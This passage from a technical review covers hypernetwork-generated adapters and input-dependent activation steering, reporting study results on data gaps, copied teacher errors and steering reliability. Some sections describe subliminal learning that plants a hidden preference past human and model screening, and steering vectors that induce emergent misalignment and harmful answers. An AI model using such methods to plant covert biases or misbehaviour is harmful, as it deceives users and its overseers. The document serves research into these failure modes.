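The change of base model does not seem to explain the difference. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) used the released Doc-to-LoRA generators, including the one for Gemma, and also found small or mixed effects. With an adapter generated from an unrelated document, Gemma's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.8% on a small set of multiple-choice questions and from 10.0% to 13.5% on school maths problems. It fell from 31.5% to 28.0% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. So a generator trained only on related queries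 can produce adapters that do little harm to performance on unrelated ones, and the original test's particular set-up probably explains much of the large loss found there. Neither study added unrelated queries to the training data, so the proposed remedy remains untested.

### Documents that contradict what the model knows

The data gap with the clearest consequences is the shortage of documents that contradict the base model. Educational web pages mostly agree with what a language model has already learned, so they contain few examples from which the generator could learn to override that knowledge. Yet someone might convert a new price list or an amended regulation into an adapter precisely because the model's knowledge is out of date.

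Cheng and colleagues wrote 194 questions about documents that contradict known facts, for example by moving the capital of France to Lyon. Doc-to-LoRA on Gemma gave the document's answer in 57.8% of cases when the contradicted fact was only lightly established, and in 46.4% when it was as basic as the formula for water. With 60 to 70 questions in each group, that difference could be due to chance. They found a more convincing difference when they sorted the questions by how much probability the base model gave to the old answer. Success fell from 68% in the lowest quarter to 16% in the highest.

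They explain this as a contest between two quantities. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the highest score wins. Let Δ_prior be the base model's lead for the old answer over the document's answer, and let Δ_lora be the amount by which the adapter shifts the gap in the document's favour. The document's answer then beats the old one when

Δ_lora > Δ_prior

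The training documents didn't contradict facts that the base model has learned strongly, so the generator didn't learn to make Δ_lora larger for such facts. When a new document does contradict one, the adapter shifts the model toward what the document says, but often not far enough.

Cheng and colleagues report, as their strongest evidence, that the inequality predicted the outcome for all 194 questions. That agreement is close to guaranteed, because they calculate Δ_lora by subtracting the logits without the adapter from the logits with it. Δ_lora − Δ_prior is therefore the document answer's final lead, which is the result being predicted. An intervention gives better support. Multiplying the adapter by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it was largest, with no retraining, raised success on the most basic facts from 46.4% to 60.9%. A stronger boost, applied only when the base model seemed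 confident of its own answer, raised it to 71.0%. The adapter evidently contained the right information, but at too low a strength.

It is less certain that the missing documents caused the weakness, because Cheng and colleagues did not retrain the generator on contradictory documents. The results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that the data are only part of the cause, and that a better generator can make up for some of what they lack. Their three generators had the same training passages, but CLIK followed contradictory documents 56.1% of the time, compared with 37.9% for Doc-to-LoRA. CLIK computes the whole adapter jointly, while Doc-to-LoRA computes it layer by layer.

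SHINE's training probably also included few examples in which the adapter and the prompt supplied conflicting facts, or facts that had to be combined, because its purpose is to answer without the document in the prompt. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave SHINE one false fact through the adapter and a different one through the prompt, on 3,268 questions that the base model could answer correctly. The model followed the prompt in 57.1% of cases, the adapter in 27.2% and its original knowledge in 8.8%. Swapping the two false facts hardly changed these proportions, so the choice depended more on a fact's location than on its content. The model also could not reliably combine facts from the adapter, the prompt and its original knowledge to answer a question that needed all three. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether a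 lack of training examples explains these results.

### Long answers that come with the document

An accidental correlation can involve a less specific feature than dialect, such as the form of the answers. Zhong and colleagues used data in which every document came with long, free-form answers and no query specified a format. They then tested the generators on questions that began with an instruction to output only the answer.

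On ROPES, a benchmark that requires applying background knowledge to a new situation, the base model scored 57.1 out of 100 with the passage in its prompt and 35.6 without it. The retrained Doc-to-LoRA scored 12.1, so the model did far worse with an adapter made from the right document than with no document. The modified model usually included the answer but added many other words. Its responses contained 90.3% of the words in the reference answers, almost the same as for the base model with the passage, but only 8.0% of the words it wrote were in the reference answers, against 52.7% for the base model.

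Here the adapter seems to have encoded a tendency to give long answers as well as the document's facts. The original Doc-to-LoRA, trained on queries whose templates asked for short answers, reached about 91% of the in-context score on ROPES. This suggests that the training format is a cause, although the original also used a different base model, which may explain some of the difference. The generator's design also matters, since CLIK scored 49.4 after training on the same long answers.

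This correlation was the same for every document, and it showed up on an ordinary benchmark. A correlation with a feature that only a minority of inputs have, as in the dialect example, would barely change an average score. Evidence about correlations of this second kind comes mainly from studies where the conditioning input describes a person or reveals something about them.

### Errors copied from a teacher

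In the two-feature example, the remedy was to add dialect messages with target 0. Suppose a teacher model writes those targets and sets them to −0.3 instead, giving dialect speakers slightly shorter answers than other people. Training now gives the generator w₂ = −0.3 and w₁ = −0.7. The training data contains all the necessary combinations and the generator fits it perfectly, but dialect speakers still get shorter answers. A request for brevity in the standard language also has only 70% of its intended effect, even though no target for such a message was wrong.

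Most measured cases of copying from a teacher involve style. For example, Doc-to-LoRA learned wordiness from Mistral 7B, which gives wordy answers even when told to output only the answer, so the generator had copied a failure to follow instructions. The share of words in Mistral's responses that were also in the reference answer was almost the same with the passage in the prompt (44.3%) as with the generated adapter (44.7%).

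The experiments on contradictory documents show how a teacher's errors could undermine an attempt to fill a gap in the training data. Doc-to-LoRA's teacher is Gemma with the document in its prompt, and it followed the document on only about 64% of the well-established facts. If the developers only added contradictory documents to the training data, more than a third of the new targets about such facts would therefore teach the generator to ignore the document. Cheng and colleagues found that explicitly telling Gemma to trust the document over its prior knowledge raised its success to 99.2%. Giving the teacher that instruction while it writes the targets, but leaving it out of the student's prompt, might solve the problem, though nobody in these studies tried it.

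Mistral followed 98.3% of such documents when they were in its prompt, on a sample of 60 questions, but Doc-to-LoRA on Mistral scored only 53.6% on the most basic facts. For that model, nearly all of the failure therefore comes from the generator or the choice of training documents rather than the teacher.

### Flaws copied from existing adapters

When a generator learns by copying a library of adapters, as in one version of Text-to-LoRA, some flaws would carry over more strongly than others. Suppose ten adapters have descriptions so similar that the encoder can't tell them apart. A generator that minimises squared error will output their average for all ten. A flaw in just one of them shrinks to a tenth of its size, while a flaw that all ten share keeps its full size. Lossy copying could therefore remove flaws specific to single training runs, but not a bias common to the whole library,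 which is likely if the datasets came from similar sources. This argument rests on arithmetic, and none of the studies so far has planted a flaw in a library and measured how much of it appears in the generated adapters.

A generator can also learn from the behaviour of existing adapters. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) trains its generator by distillation from an existing adapter and reports that this helps. *Latent Merger* uses a similar method to combine several documents into one adapter. For each training question, the teacher is the base model with an adapter generated from only the relevant passage.

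The limits of such a teacher appear in questions that need two documents at once. A merger trained this way on SQuAD answered 36.0% of them correctly, the same as plain averaging with no training. The score rose to 42.0% when the researchers used more varied data and, for the two-document questions, replaced the teacher with the base model given both documents. Because they changed the data and the teacher together, the result doesn't show which change mattered. It is consistent with the idea that a generator can't learn to connect documents from teachers given only one.

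### Would generated adapters share a flaw?

If a flaw gets into a generator, it matters how many of its adapters will have it. *Latent Merger*, from November 2026, compares adapters for 500 SQuAD passages. It treats each adapter's complete change to the weights as one vector, scales all the vectors to the same length and measures the cosine of the angle between each pair. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

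| Adapters | Base model | Average size | Average cosine | Share of variation in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the passage text | Gemma 2 2B | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the passage text | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | Gemma 2 2B | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
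| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

If each scaled adapter is the sum of a shared part S and a document-specific part D, and the specific parts are at right angles to S and to one another, then the average cosine equals the squared length of S. By this measure, 89% of a SHINE adapter is common to all documents, compared with 14% for Doc-to-LoRA and almost nothing for adapters trained separately. The last two columns of the table agree so closely because, under this model, they measure nearly the same thing.

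A flaw in S, the shared part, would appear in every adapter, but a given flaw may not be in S. S may consist mostly of something harmless and necessary, such as the tendency to answer as though a text were available. Similar weights also don't reliably produce similar behaviour. An adapter acts on activations, so a large difference in weights has little effect if few activations point in the relevant direction, while a small difference can change an answer. All 500 passages were Wikipedia paragraphs, so adapters for a contract, a poem and a chat log might have less in common.

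Results from adding adapters together suggest that the shared part, S, affects behaviour. The sum of five SHINE adapters includes S five times over, and the resulting model scored 0.0 on SQuAD. Dividing the sum by five, which returns S to its normal strength, raised the score to 29.2. With ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters, the score was 0.6 for the sum and 18.6 after dividing it by ten. This is weak evidence at best, because the division also scales down the document-specific parts by the same factor.

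Zhong and colleagues provide firmer evidence that much of an adapter can be the same for every document. In CLIK's adapters, most of the variation between documents was in one of the two matrices for each layer's down projection. Their variant CLIK-B generates only that matrix and shares one trained copy of the rest of the adapter across all documents, so it generates 1.5 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million. Its average score over six benchmarks fell from 30.0 to 26.4, which was still higher than the scores of both competing generators. The score fell most, proportionally, on questions that require combining several facts.

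A design like this has a safety advantage that its developers don't discuss. They point out that part of the fixed portion can be permanently merged into the base model. A developer could then test that part before deployment like any static fine-tune, and a flaw in it would be visible. The test still wouldn't cover what the generated matrices add for a particular document.

To test whether adapters share a flaw, researchers could average a few hundred of them, apply the average to the base model and look for the flaw, then subtract the average from each adapter and look again. The geometry gives reason to suspect shared flaws, but neither *Latent Merger* nor Zhong and colleagues measured them this way.

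### Signals that screening doesn't find

All four routes involve problems that a careful reader could, in principle, find in the data. Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that some problems can't be found this way. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference or bias from training data that appear unrelated to it, such as sequences of numbers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned the model Qwen3-14B on 8,747 harmless-looking examples that people and language models had screened to remove any reference to Ronald Reagan. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% afterwards. Neither a keyword search of the data nor a review by GPT-4o predicted any bias. A dataset meant to promote pandas raised the preference for them only from 13.4% to 30.0%, and one meant to promote New York City reduced the preference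 for it from 75.8% to 3.4%.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to predict such shifts before training. They run the untrained model on the dataset and average its activations, then add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions and check whether its preferences change. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise to 22.0%, much smaller than the actual rise. For New York City, it predicted a rise to 83.0%, but the preference collapsed. They also tried a range of strengths for the added signal and chose the one that gave the best result, which someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't do. The method gives better warning than a keyword search, but it isn't reliable enough to rule out such shifts.

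None of these studies tested subliminal learning with a generator, so any connection is an inference. It is plausible because a generator also learns by gradient descent from large quantities of text, often written by a model. If the hidden signal ran through all the data, the resulting preference would probably end up in the part that all the adapters share. If the signal occurred only in the answers that accompany one type of document, the generator could learn to produce the preference only in adapters generated from that type. Static fine-tuning has no equivalent of this second case because it produces a single adapter.

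### Repairing the training data

The most direct fix is to add the missing combinations to the training data, as with the dialect messages, but someone has to think of them first. Twenty yes-or-no features give 760 combinations of two features and their values, which a developer could cover, but more than a million combinations of all twenty, which is too many to write by hand.

Varied training data can partly substitute for examples of the target task. Zhong and colleagues trained CLIK on four different collections of text and tested each version on SQuAD. Training on SQuAD itself gave the worst result, 20.9, although those data matched the test exactly in subject and format. MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages, gave 39.5, and a broad collection of educational pages gave 46.3. Adding the training sets of SQuAD, DROP and ROPES to the educational pages improved the average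 on those three benchmarks by only 0.9 points, with most of the gain on DROP. Similarly, removing such examples from Doc-to-LoRA's training data hurt it only on DROP. Variety therefore helps a generator with new documents of a familiar kind. These ablations measured only correct answers, so they don't show whether variety also removes biases.

The training objective affects how well a generator handles inputs unlike its training data. Doc-to-LoRA was trained to put the passage into the adapter and leave the question in the prompt, and Charakorn and colleagues tested it with the two swapped. Halfway through training, a version trained to match the teacher's full probability distribution recovered 38.5% of the words in the reference answers, while a version trained only to predict the next word recovered 23.5%. The next-word version was therefore 39% worse on the swapped task, compared with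 7% worse on the ordinary one.

Charakorn and colleagues propose adding unrelated queries to the training data. If the teacher produces the targets for these queries with the document still in its prompt, the generator will learn to reproduce the slight distraction that the document causes. In the probes by Zhong and colleagues, this distraction lowered the base model's accuracy by 2.2%. Taking the targets from the base model without the document would avoid the problem, because the ideal adapter leaves the model's response to an unrelated query unchanged.

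Some repairs do not change the training data. Cheng and colleagues add a gate that switches the adapter off if the question and the document have no words in common. With the gate, Gemma's scores on maths and TruthfulQA matched the base model's or came within 0.3 points of them. In its simple form, the gate wrongly switched the adapter off for 3 of 20 questions that used a synonym or abbreviation, such as "WHO" for a document about the World Health Organization. A short list of acronyms fixed these errors. But the gate only helps with unrelated questions. The dialect speaker's question is about the right subject, so the gate would leave the adapter on and the answer would still be too short.

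## Activation changes computed separately for each input

A generated change can be as small as a single steering vector added to the activations at one layer. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, that vector has 4,096 entries, whereas a generated adapter can have millions. Developers build steering vectors from examples, so flaws in the examples end up in the vectors. In input-dependent methods, data also determine when to steer, in which direction and at which layer.

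### Building a vector from contrasting examples

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, needs pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, took theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question of this type proposes replacing the model's core goal with an equally helpful and equally dangerous one, and offers the answers "(A)" for accepting and "(B)" for objecting. If the vector should make the model more willing to accept such changes, A is the positive answer. The recipe has three steps:

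1. Run the model on the question followed by the positive answer, and record the activations at the answer letter in a chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the negative answer, and subtract the second set of activations from the first.
3. Average the differences over all the questions.

As a formula, with a for the recorded activations, x for a question and y₊ and y₋ for its two answers,

v = average of [ a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋) ]

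Subtraction removes whatever the two texts have in common, such as the subject of the question. Tan and colleagues also randomised which letter marked the positive answer, because otherwise the vector might encode just the letter "A".

The system applies the vector v by replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative α pushes it away from the behaviour. A small α may have no visible effect, while a large one makes the text incoherent. The effect also depends on the layer. Tan and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and chose layer 13 of 32.

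### Steerability and anti-steerable inputs

For one question, a model's propensity is the score (logit) it gives the positive answer minus the score it gives the negative one. Tan and colleagues measure propensity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. An invented example with three strengths shows how the slope can differ between inputs:

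| Propensity at strength | −1 | 0 | 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Second input | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 |

Steering at strength 1 raises the probability of the positive answer from 62% to 95% for the first input and lowers it from 73% to 52% for the second. The second input has a negative slope, so it is anti-steerable, but the average slope is 0.65, which looks like moderate success. A negative slope means that steering made the positive answer less likely, not that the model's answer is wrong. The model still slightly prefers the positive answer for the second input.

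Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative slopes for all 40 behaviours they tested, and for several behaviours almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (November 2026) still describes the reliability of steering as inconsistent across concepts and datasets.

### What else the examples put into a vector

A steering vector contains every systematic difference between the positive and negative examples, including accidental ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by building vectors for ten concepts from two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The skewed set reduced the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306 (out of 2), a fall of 46%. The cosine between the resulting vector and the topic's direction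 was 0.849, so the vector mostly encoded the topic. When they subtracted that direction, the score recovered to 0.583. This is direct evidence that curating the examples matters, although the skew was extreme and the vectors were fixed rather than computed for each input.

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters in their training examples, and also "Yes" and "No", but some behaviours were still much easier to steer when the positive answer was B, and others when it was A. The vector can't be the whole explanation, because the training data favoured neither letter.

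*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in tasks with two labels, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If nearly all of a model's mistakes are on one label, contrasting its successes with its failures mostly captures a preference for the other label. Steering can then override the model's answers without improving its reasoning.

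Developers can check the examples before using a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviours and found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. This may explain why Tan and colleagues found that the dataset often predicts steerability better than the model does. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from that finding.

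### Steering only when a condition holds

The simplest way to make steering depend on the input is to switch a fixed vector on and off:

h + α · 1{x ∈ C} · v

The term 1{x ∈ C} is 1 if the input x meets condition C and 0 otherwise. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They built a second vector, c, from contrasting prompts and measured the cosine between the activation h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The system steers when this value is on the chosen side of a threshold. (Their implementation also applies a nonlinear function to the projection.) They chose the layer, the threshold and the side through a search over the training prompts. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the resulting rule was to steer when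 the value at layer 7 was below 0.048.

Conditional steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Unconditional steering increased refusals of both kinds of prompt.

The condition depends on the prompts chosen to define it. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a random instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset, as the harmless example. The harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so a condition that detected the style of Alpaca instructions could have scored well without detecting harm. A second experiment controlled for this better, because all its prompts came from the same Alpaca instructions, either unchanged or rewritten to fit one of five categories. In that experiment, a rule to refuse everything outside one category worked better for hate speech than for legal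 opinions, which are closer in meaning to the other categories.

The vector is still fixed, and the input determines only whether it is added. *GAPS* (2026) lists successors that use a trained probe to adjust the vector's strength.

### Predicting the vector

A single direction is a poor fit when the right behaviour differs between inputs. A safe response to a request for help with hacking is a refusal, while a safe response to a question about investments might recommend an adviser. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, therefore train a small network g to predict a vector for each input:

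h + α · g(x)

They use LLaVA-v1.5, a model that reads images as well as text, and train g as follows:

1. For each training input, write two continuations, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing the undesired behaviour.
2. Run the model on the input with each continuation, and subtract the activations at the last token. This gives a target vector, z, for that input.
3. Run the model on the input alone and record an activation, which is all that g receives.
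4. Train g, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, to minimise the squared distance between its output and z.

People choose the continuations, and Parekh and colleagues measured how much that choice matters. Their safety benchmark covers twelve scenarios. In nine, the continuations contrast treating a request as harmful with treating it as safe. In the other three, which cover legal, financial and health questions, they contrast deferring to a human expert with relying on AI. The table compares the methods on held-out queries. The first column of figures gives the share of answers that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, averaged over a range of cut-offs.

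| Method | Unsafe answers | Answers that refer the user to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| Fixed vector, harm continuations for all inputs | 8.9% | 27.6% |
| Fixed vector, average over both kinds | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Predicted vector | 8.2% | 39.5% |

With a fixed vector, changing the continuations nearly doubled the share of unsafe answers. The predicted vector avoids the compromise, but its advantage over the best fixed vector is small in each column. All the percentages for expert referrals are multiples of 1/76, which suggests that there were 76 such test queries and that the predicted vector's advantage was five answers.

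Prediction has a clearer advantage on questions about whether an object appears in an image. The desired continuation was the correct answer, which was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so averaging cancels much of the difference. On the hardest questions, the fixed vector lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 76.2%, while the predicted vector raised it to 79.2%. To do this, g has to detect from the activations whether the object is there, so it is partly a classifier trained on labelled answers.

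Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their continuations may not be the best ones. Because g predicts a vector for each input, a poor choice of continuations can also affect only some inputs. If the continuations for health questions were badly written, g could learn bad vectors for those questions and good ones for everything else.

### Predicting the layer

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil and colleagues also predict the layer:

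h⁽ℓ⁾ + α · v⁽ℓ⁾, with ℓ = f(x)

Here f chooses a layer ℓ for the input x, and v⁽ℓ⁾ is the fixed vector for that layer. Replacing v⁽ℓ⁾ with g⁽ℓ⁾(x) makes both the vector and the layer depend on the input. To support choosing the layer for each input, Gadgil and colleagues built a toy model with four possible inputs and compared steering at two of its three layers. Each input moves in the intended direction when steered at one of these layers and in the opposite direction when steered at the other, and the layer that works differs between inputs. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer.

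To get training labels for f, Gadgil and colleagues steer at every layer in turn for each training question and record the layer with the highest steerability. They then train a small network to predict that layer from an embedding of the prompt. There are only 400 training questions per behaviour, so some labels are very rare. For one behaviour, the model's awareness of being a language model, each of four layers was best for only one question.

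f cannot choose a layer that was never the best in training. This leaves it 24 of Llama's 32 layers on average, and only 17 for two of the behaviours. If the best layer for a new input is one of those excluded, f has to choose another. This may reduce performance only modestly, because the second- and third-best layers also outperformed the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best did not.

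Gadgil and colleagues changed each question's label from its best layer to whichever of its top three layers was most common in the dataset. This raised the share of steerable examples for Llama from 91.8% to 93.0%. The new labels were less accurate for individual questions but gave better results overall, because the network had more examples of each label.

The labels for positive and negative answers matter even more, because they define what counts as success. Gadgil and colleagues describe the positive direction for narcissism as having no narcissistic tendencies. But in their example, "Yes" is the positive answer to whether the model would say "I should be entitled to any accolades which I deserve". This may only be an error in the description. If the data have the same reversal, high steerability for that behaviour means steering makes the model more narcissistic.

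### How many failures does input dependence repair?

The main test covers 13 behaviours, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which are used for testing. Eight of the behaviours concern personality, politics or ethics, and five concern risks from advanced AI, such as accepting a new goal. The table shows the percentage of inputs with a positive slope and includes two open-ended tasks.

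| Task and model | Fixed vector and layer | Predicted layer only | Predicted vector only | Both predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 75.4 | 84.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 83.3 | 85.4 | 87.5 | 91.8 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-32B | 52.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 63.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 62.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
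| Truthfulness, Qwen3-32B | 51.6 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Safety, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.7 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 47.3 |
| Safety, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 66.7 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Safety, Qwen3-32B | 52.8 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 52.4 |

Making the activation change depend on the input reduces failures on the multiple-choice questions, from 24.6% to 8.2% on Llama. Most of this reduction comes from predicting the vector, and predicting the layer as well adds 1.9 points.

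But 8.2% is still about 530 of the 6,500 test questions, and the average steerability of 2.36 does not show these failures. The shares are also net figures, so they would not reveal whether steering newly fails on some inputs that the fixed vector handled well. However, some of the remaining failures may be trivial, because the measure counts a slope just below zero the same as a steeply negative one.

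The main test models are old. Llama-2-7B-Chat came out in July 2023 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat in February 2024. Qwen3-32B, from April 2025, is newer but also well behind current models. On Qwen3, the fixed vector does barely better than chance, so computing the change separately for each input corrects more failures than on the other two models. It still doesn't have the intended effect on about a fifth of the inputs.

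#### Prompts that encourage or discourage the behaviour

Gadgil and colleagues trained on the plain prompt, then tested on that prompt and on four variants that added a sentence for or against the behaviour to either the system message or the user's message. One such sentence was "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology." The table again gives the percentage of steerable inputs.

| Added sentence | Llama-2, fixed | Llama-2, both predicted | Qwen-1.5, fixed | Qwen-1.5, both predicted |
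|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 91.8 |
| For, in system message | 75.0 | 97.0 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| Against, in system message | 73.6 | 96.4 | 69.3 | 91.4 |
| For, in user's message | 75.3 | 95.0 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Against, in user's message | 70.1 | 93.2 | 68.6 | 74.8 |

Both predictors still performed very well on Llama. On Qwen, when the user's message included a sentence opposing the behaviour, a quarter of the inputs could not be steered, three times the share with the plain prompt. A developer who tested only the plain prompt would have found 91.8% of inputs steerable on both models and had no reason to expect this difference between them.

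#### Open-ended answers

The safety results are much weaker. When both the vector and the layer were predicted, steering worked as intended on only 47.3% of the safety examples for Llama, slightly fewer than with a fixed vector and layer. Average steerability still rose from −0.05 to 0.33, so the average was positive even though steering did not work as intended on most of the examples.

The measure for these tasks compares the probabilities of a safer and a less safe reference response, so it doesn't show whether the text the model would write is safe. The reference responses are also imperfect. In one printed example, the safer response to a question about secretly obtaining a friend's credit card number suggests that the friend could share his password. Steering at the three best predicted layers raised the share for Llama to 61.8%, so some failures may come from intervening at only one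 layer.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a reason to expect some failures to remain. In the most common type of failure it reports, which accounts for 30% to 90% of cases, the activation for a prompt points away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as the model not representing the concept for that prompt, a problem that a better vector or layer may not solve.

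### Side effects on the rest of the answer

Steerability doesn't measure the quality of the answer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. The methods included HyperSteer and FLAS, another system that generates its intervention from a written description. No steering method beat a well-written prompt at expressing the target concept without also causing more side effects. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the answers often still expressed the concept, but they became less relevant and fluent.

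Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, found no substantial loss of fluency or coherence. They checked at a strength of 1, while Yang and colleagues increased the strength until each method reached its peak effect. Side effects generally grew with strength, so the two results are compatible.

### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) showed that a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without fine-tuning it. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added the resulting vectors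 to the original model's activations.

The original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers to the requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. The fine-tuned copy gave them for 19.8% of requests and the steered model for 23.3%. Steering also led to more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all five other models tested. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 57.5% with steering and 21.7% with fine-tuning. Vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations also increased harmful answers, while vectors made from secure code had no comparable effect. The increase therefore seems to be caused by the data used to make the vector rather than by steering itself.

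These vectors differed by layer but were the same for every query. The experiment therefore shows how much harm a vector from bad data can do, but not whether a network that predicts vectors would learn the same fault. The training objective of *Learning to Steer* would not prevent this, because g learns to reproduce whatever target vectors it is given.

The amount of harm depended heavily on the strength of the activation change. In a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at strength 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero is not evidence of safety. Testing only at strength 1 or only at strength 5 would have missed the problem.

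## Social bias when the input describes or reveals a person

When the conditioning input is someone's past messages, the generator gives each person a different model, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. That is the purpose of personalisation, but people's writing also contains hints about their age, class, ethnicity or first language, and a generator can pick up those hints even if nobody meant to supply them. The generator that shortened answers for dialect speakers is an invented example of this.

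Differences between users can be of three kinds:

- Wanted personalisation: the answer follows something the person asked for or has shown that they prefer.
- Lower quality: the system attempts the same thing for everyone but does it worse for some people, often because few people like them were in the training data.
- Stereotyped treatment: the answer changes because of the group a person seems to belong to, although the right answer doesn't depend on the group.

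*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses counterfactual fairness to separate personalisation from stereotyping. An answer is fair if it would have been the same had the user belonged to another group, all else being equal. An answer adapted to a person's apparent group alone fails this test.

A person's writing history is evidence about both the individual and the group they belong to, so it is hard to build a generator that separates the two. For example, a person might write to friends in a regional vernacular and to colleagues in formal English. An assistant should copy the vernacular when it drafts a message to a friend, but not let it affect advice about salaries. A system that generates one adapter per user applies the same adapter to both requests.

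### An adapter generated on the user's phone

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* describes a system of this kind, built at Google. The phone already has a small language model, which also does the reading for the generator:

1. The system takes eight examples of the user's past writing, each with the request it answered, and joins them into one text. In the experiments, the examples were Amazon reviews, Reddit posts or titles of academic papers.
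2. The phone's language model, with a small trained adapter added for this purpose, condenses the text into a single vector.
3. For each matrix in the new adapter, a small network reduces that vector to 16 numbers and then expands them into the matrix.
4. The phone stores the adapter and uses it for later requests. It can then delete the generator.

Training happens elsewhere, in two stages. The developers first train the reading part to give different users clearly different vectors, based on features of their language. They then train the whole generator, with data from 14,745 people for the review task. The generator makes an adapter from some of a person's reviews, and the training procedure measures how well the modified model predicts other reviews by the same person. The generator also learns to imitate a teacher model that has the person's examples in its prompt.

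The first stage rewards the system for detecting whatever distinguishes one person's language from another's, including dialect, slang and second-language grammar. The vector could therefore contain information that predicts someone's background well, without demographic labels at either stage and without anyone intending it.

The developers report three measures: the word overlap between the generated text and what the user wrote (ROUGE-1), the share of users whose overlap is higher than with one adapter shared by everybody, and the probability that the model assigns to the user's actual words. With Gemma3-1B and rank-4 adapters, average overlap on reviews rose from 33.1 to 34.1, and 77% of users gained. With rank 32, 87% gained. For academic titles, only 51% to 55% gained, depending on the model and rank.

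They report no results by demographic group. Even when 87% of users gain, a group that makes up a tenth of the users might not gain at all. Who benefits also depends on the measure. With the rank-4 adapters, the user's actual words became more probable for only 40% of reviewers and 19% of Reddit users.

The developers acknowledge that the generator would underserve an "iconoclastic" user, because it relies on new users resembling those in the training data or falling somewhere between them. They expect that only fine-tuning on the person's own data would help much. When they gave the generator another user's examples, average overlap on reviews fell to 31.9, worse than with the shared adapter.

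*PRISP*, which refines a Text-to-LoRA adapter on ten items from a user's history, also reports only averages over users.

### Profiles that state who the user is

Some generators receive demographic information directly. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Profile-to-PEFT, which generates an adapter from a written user profile. In two of the paper's datasets, the profiles describe the user's demographics and personality.

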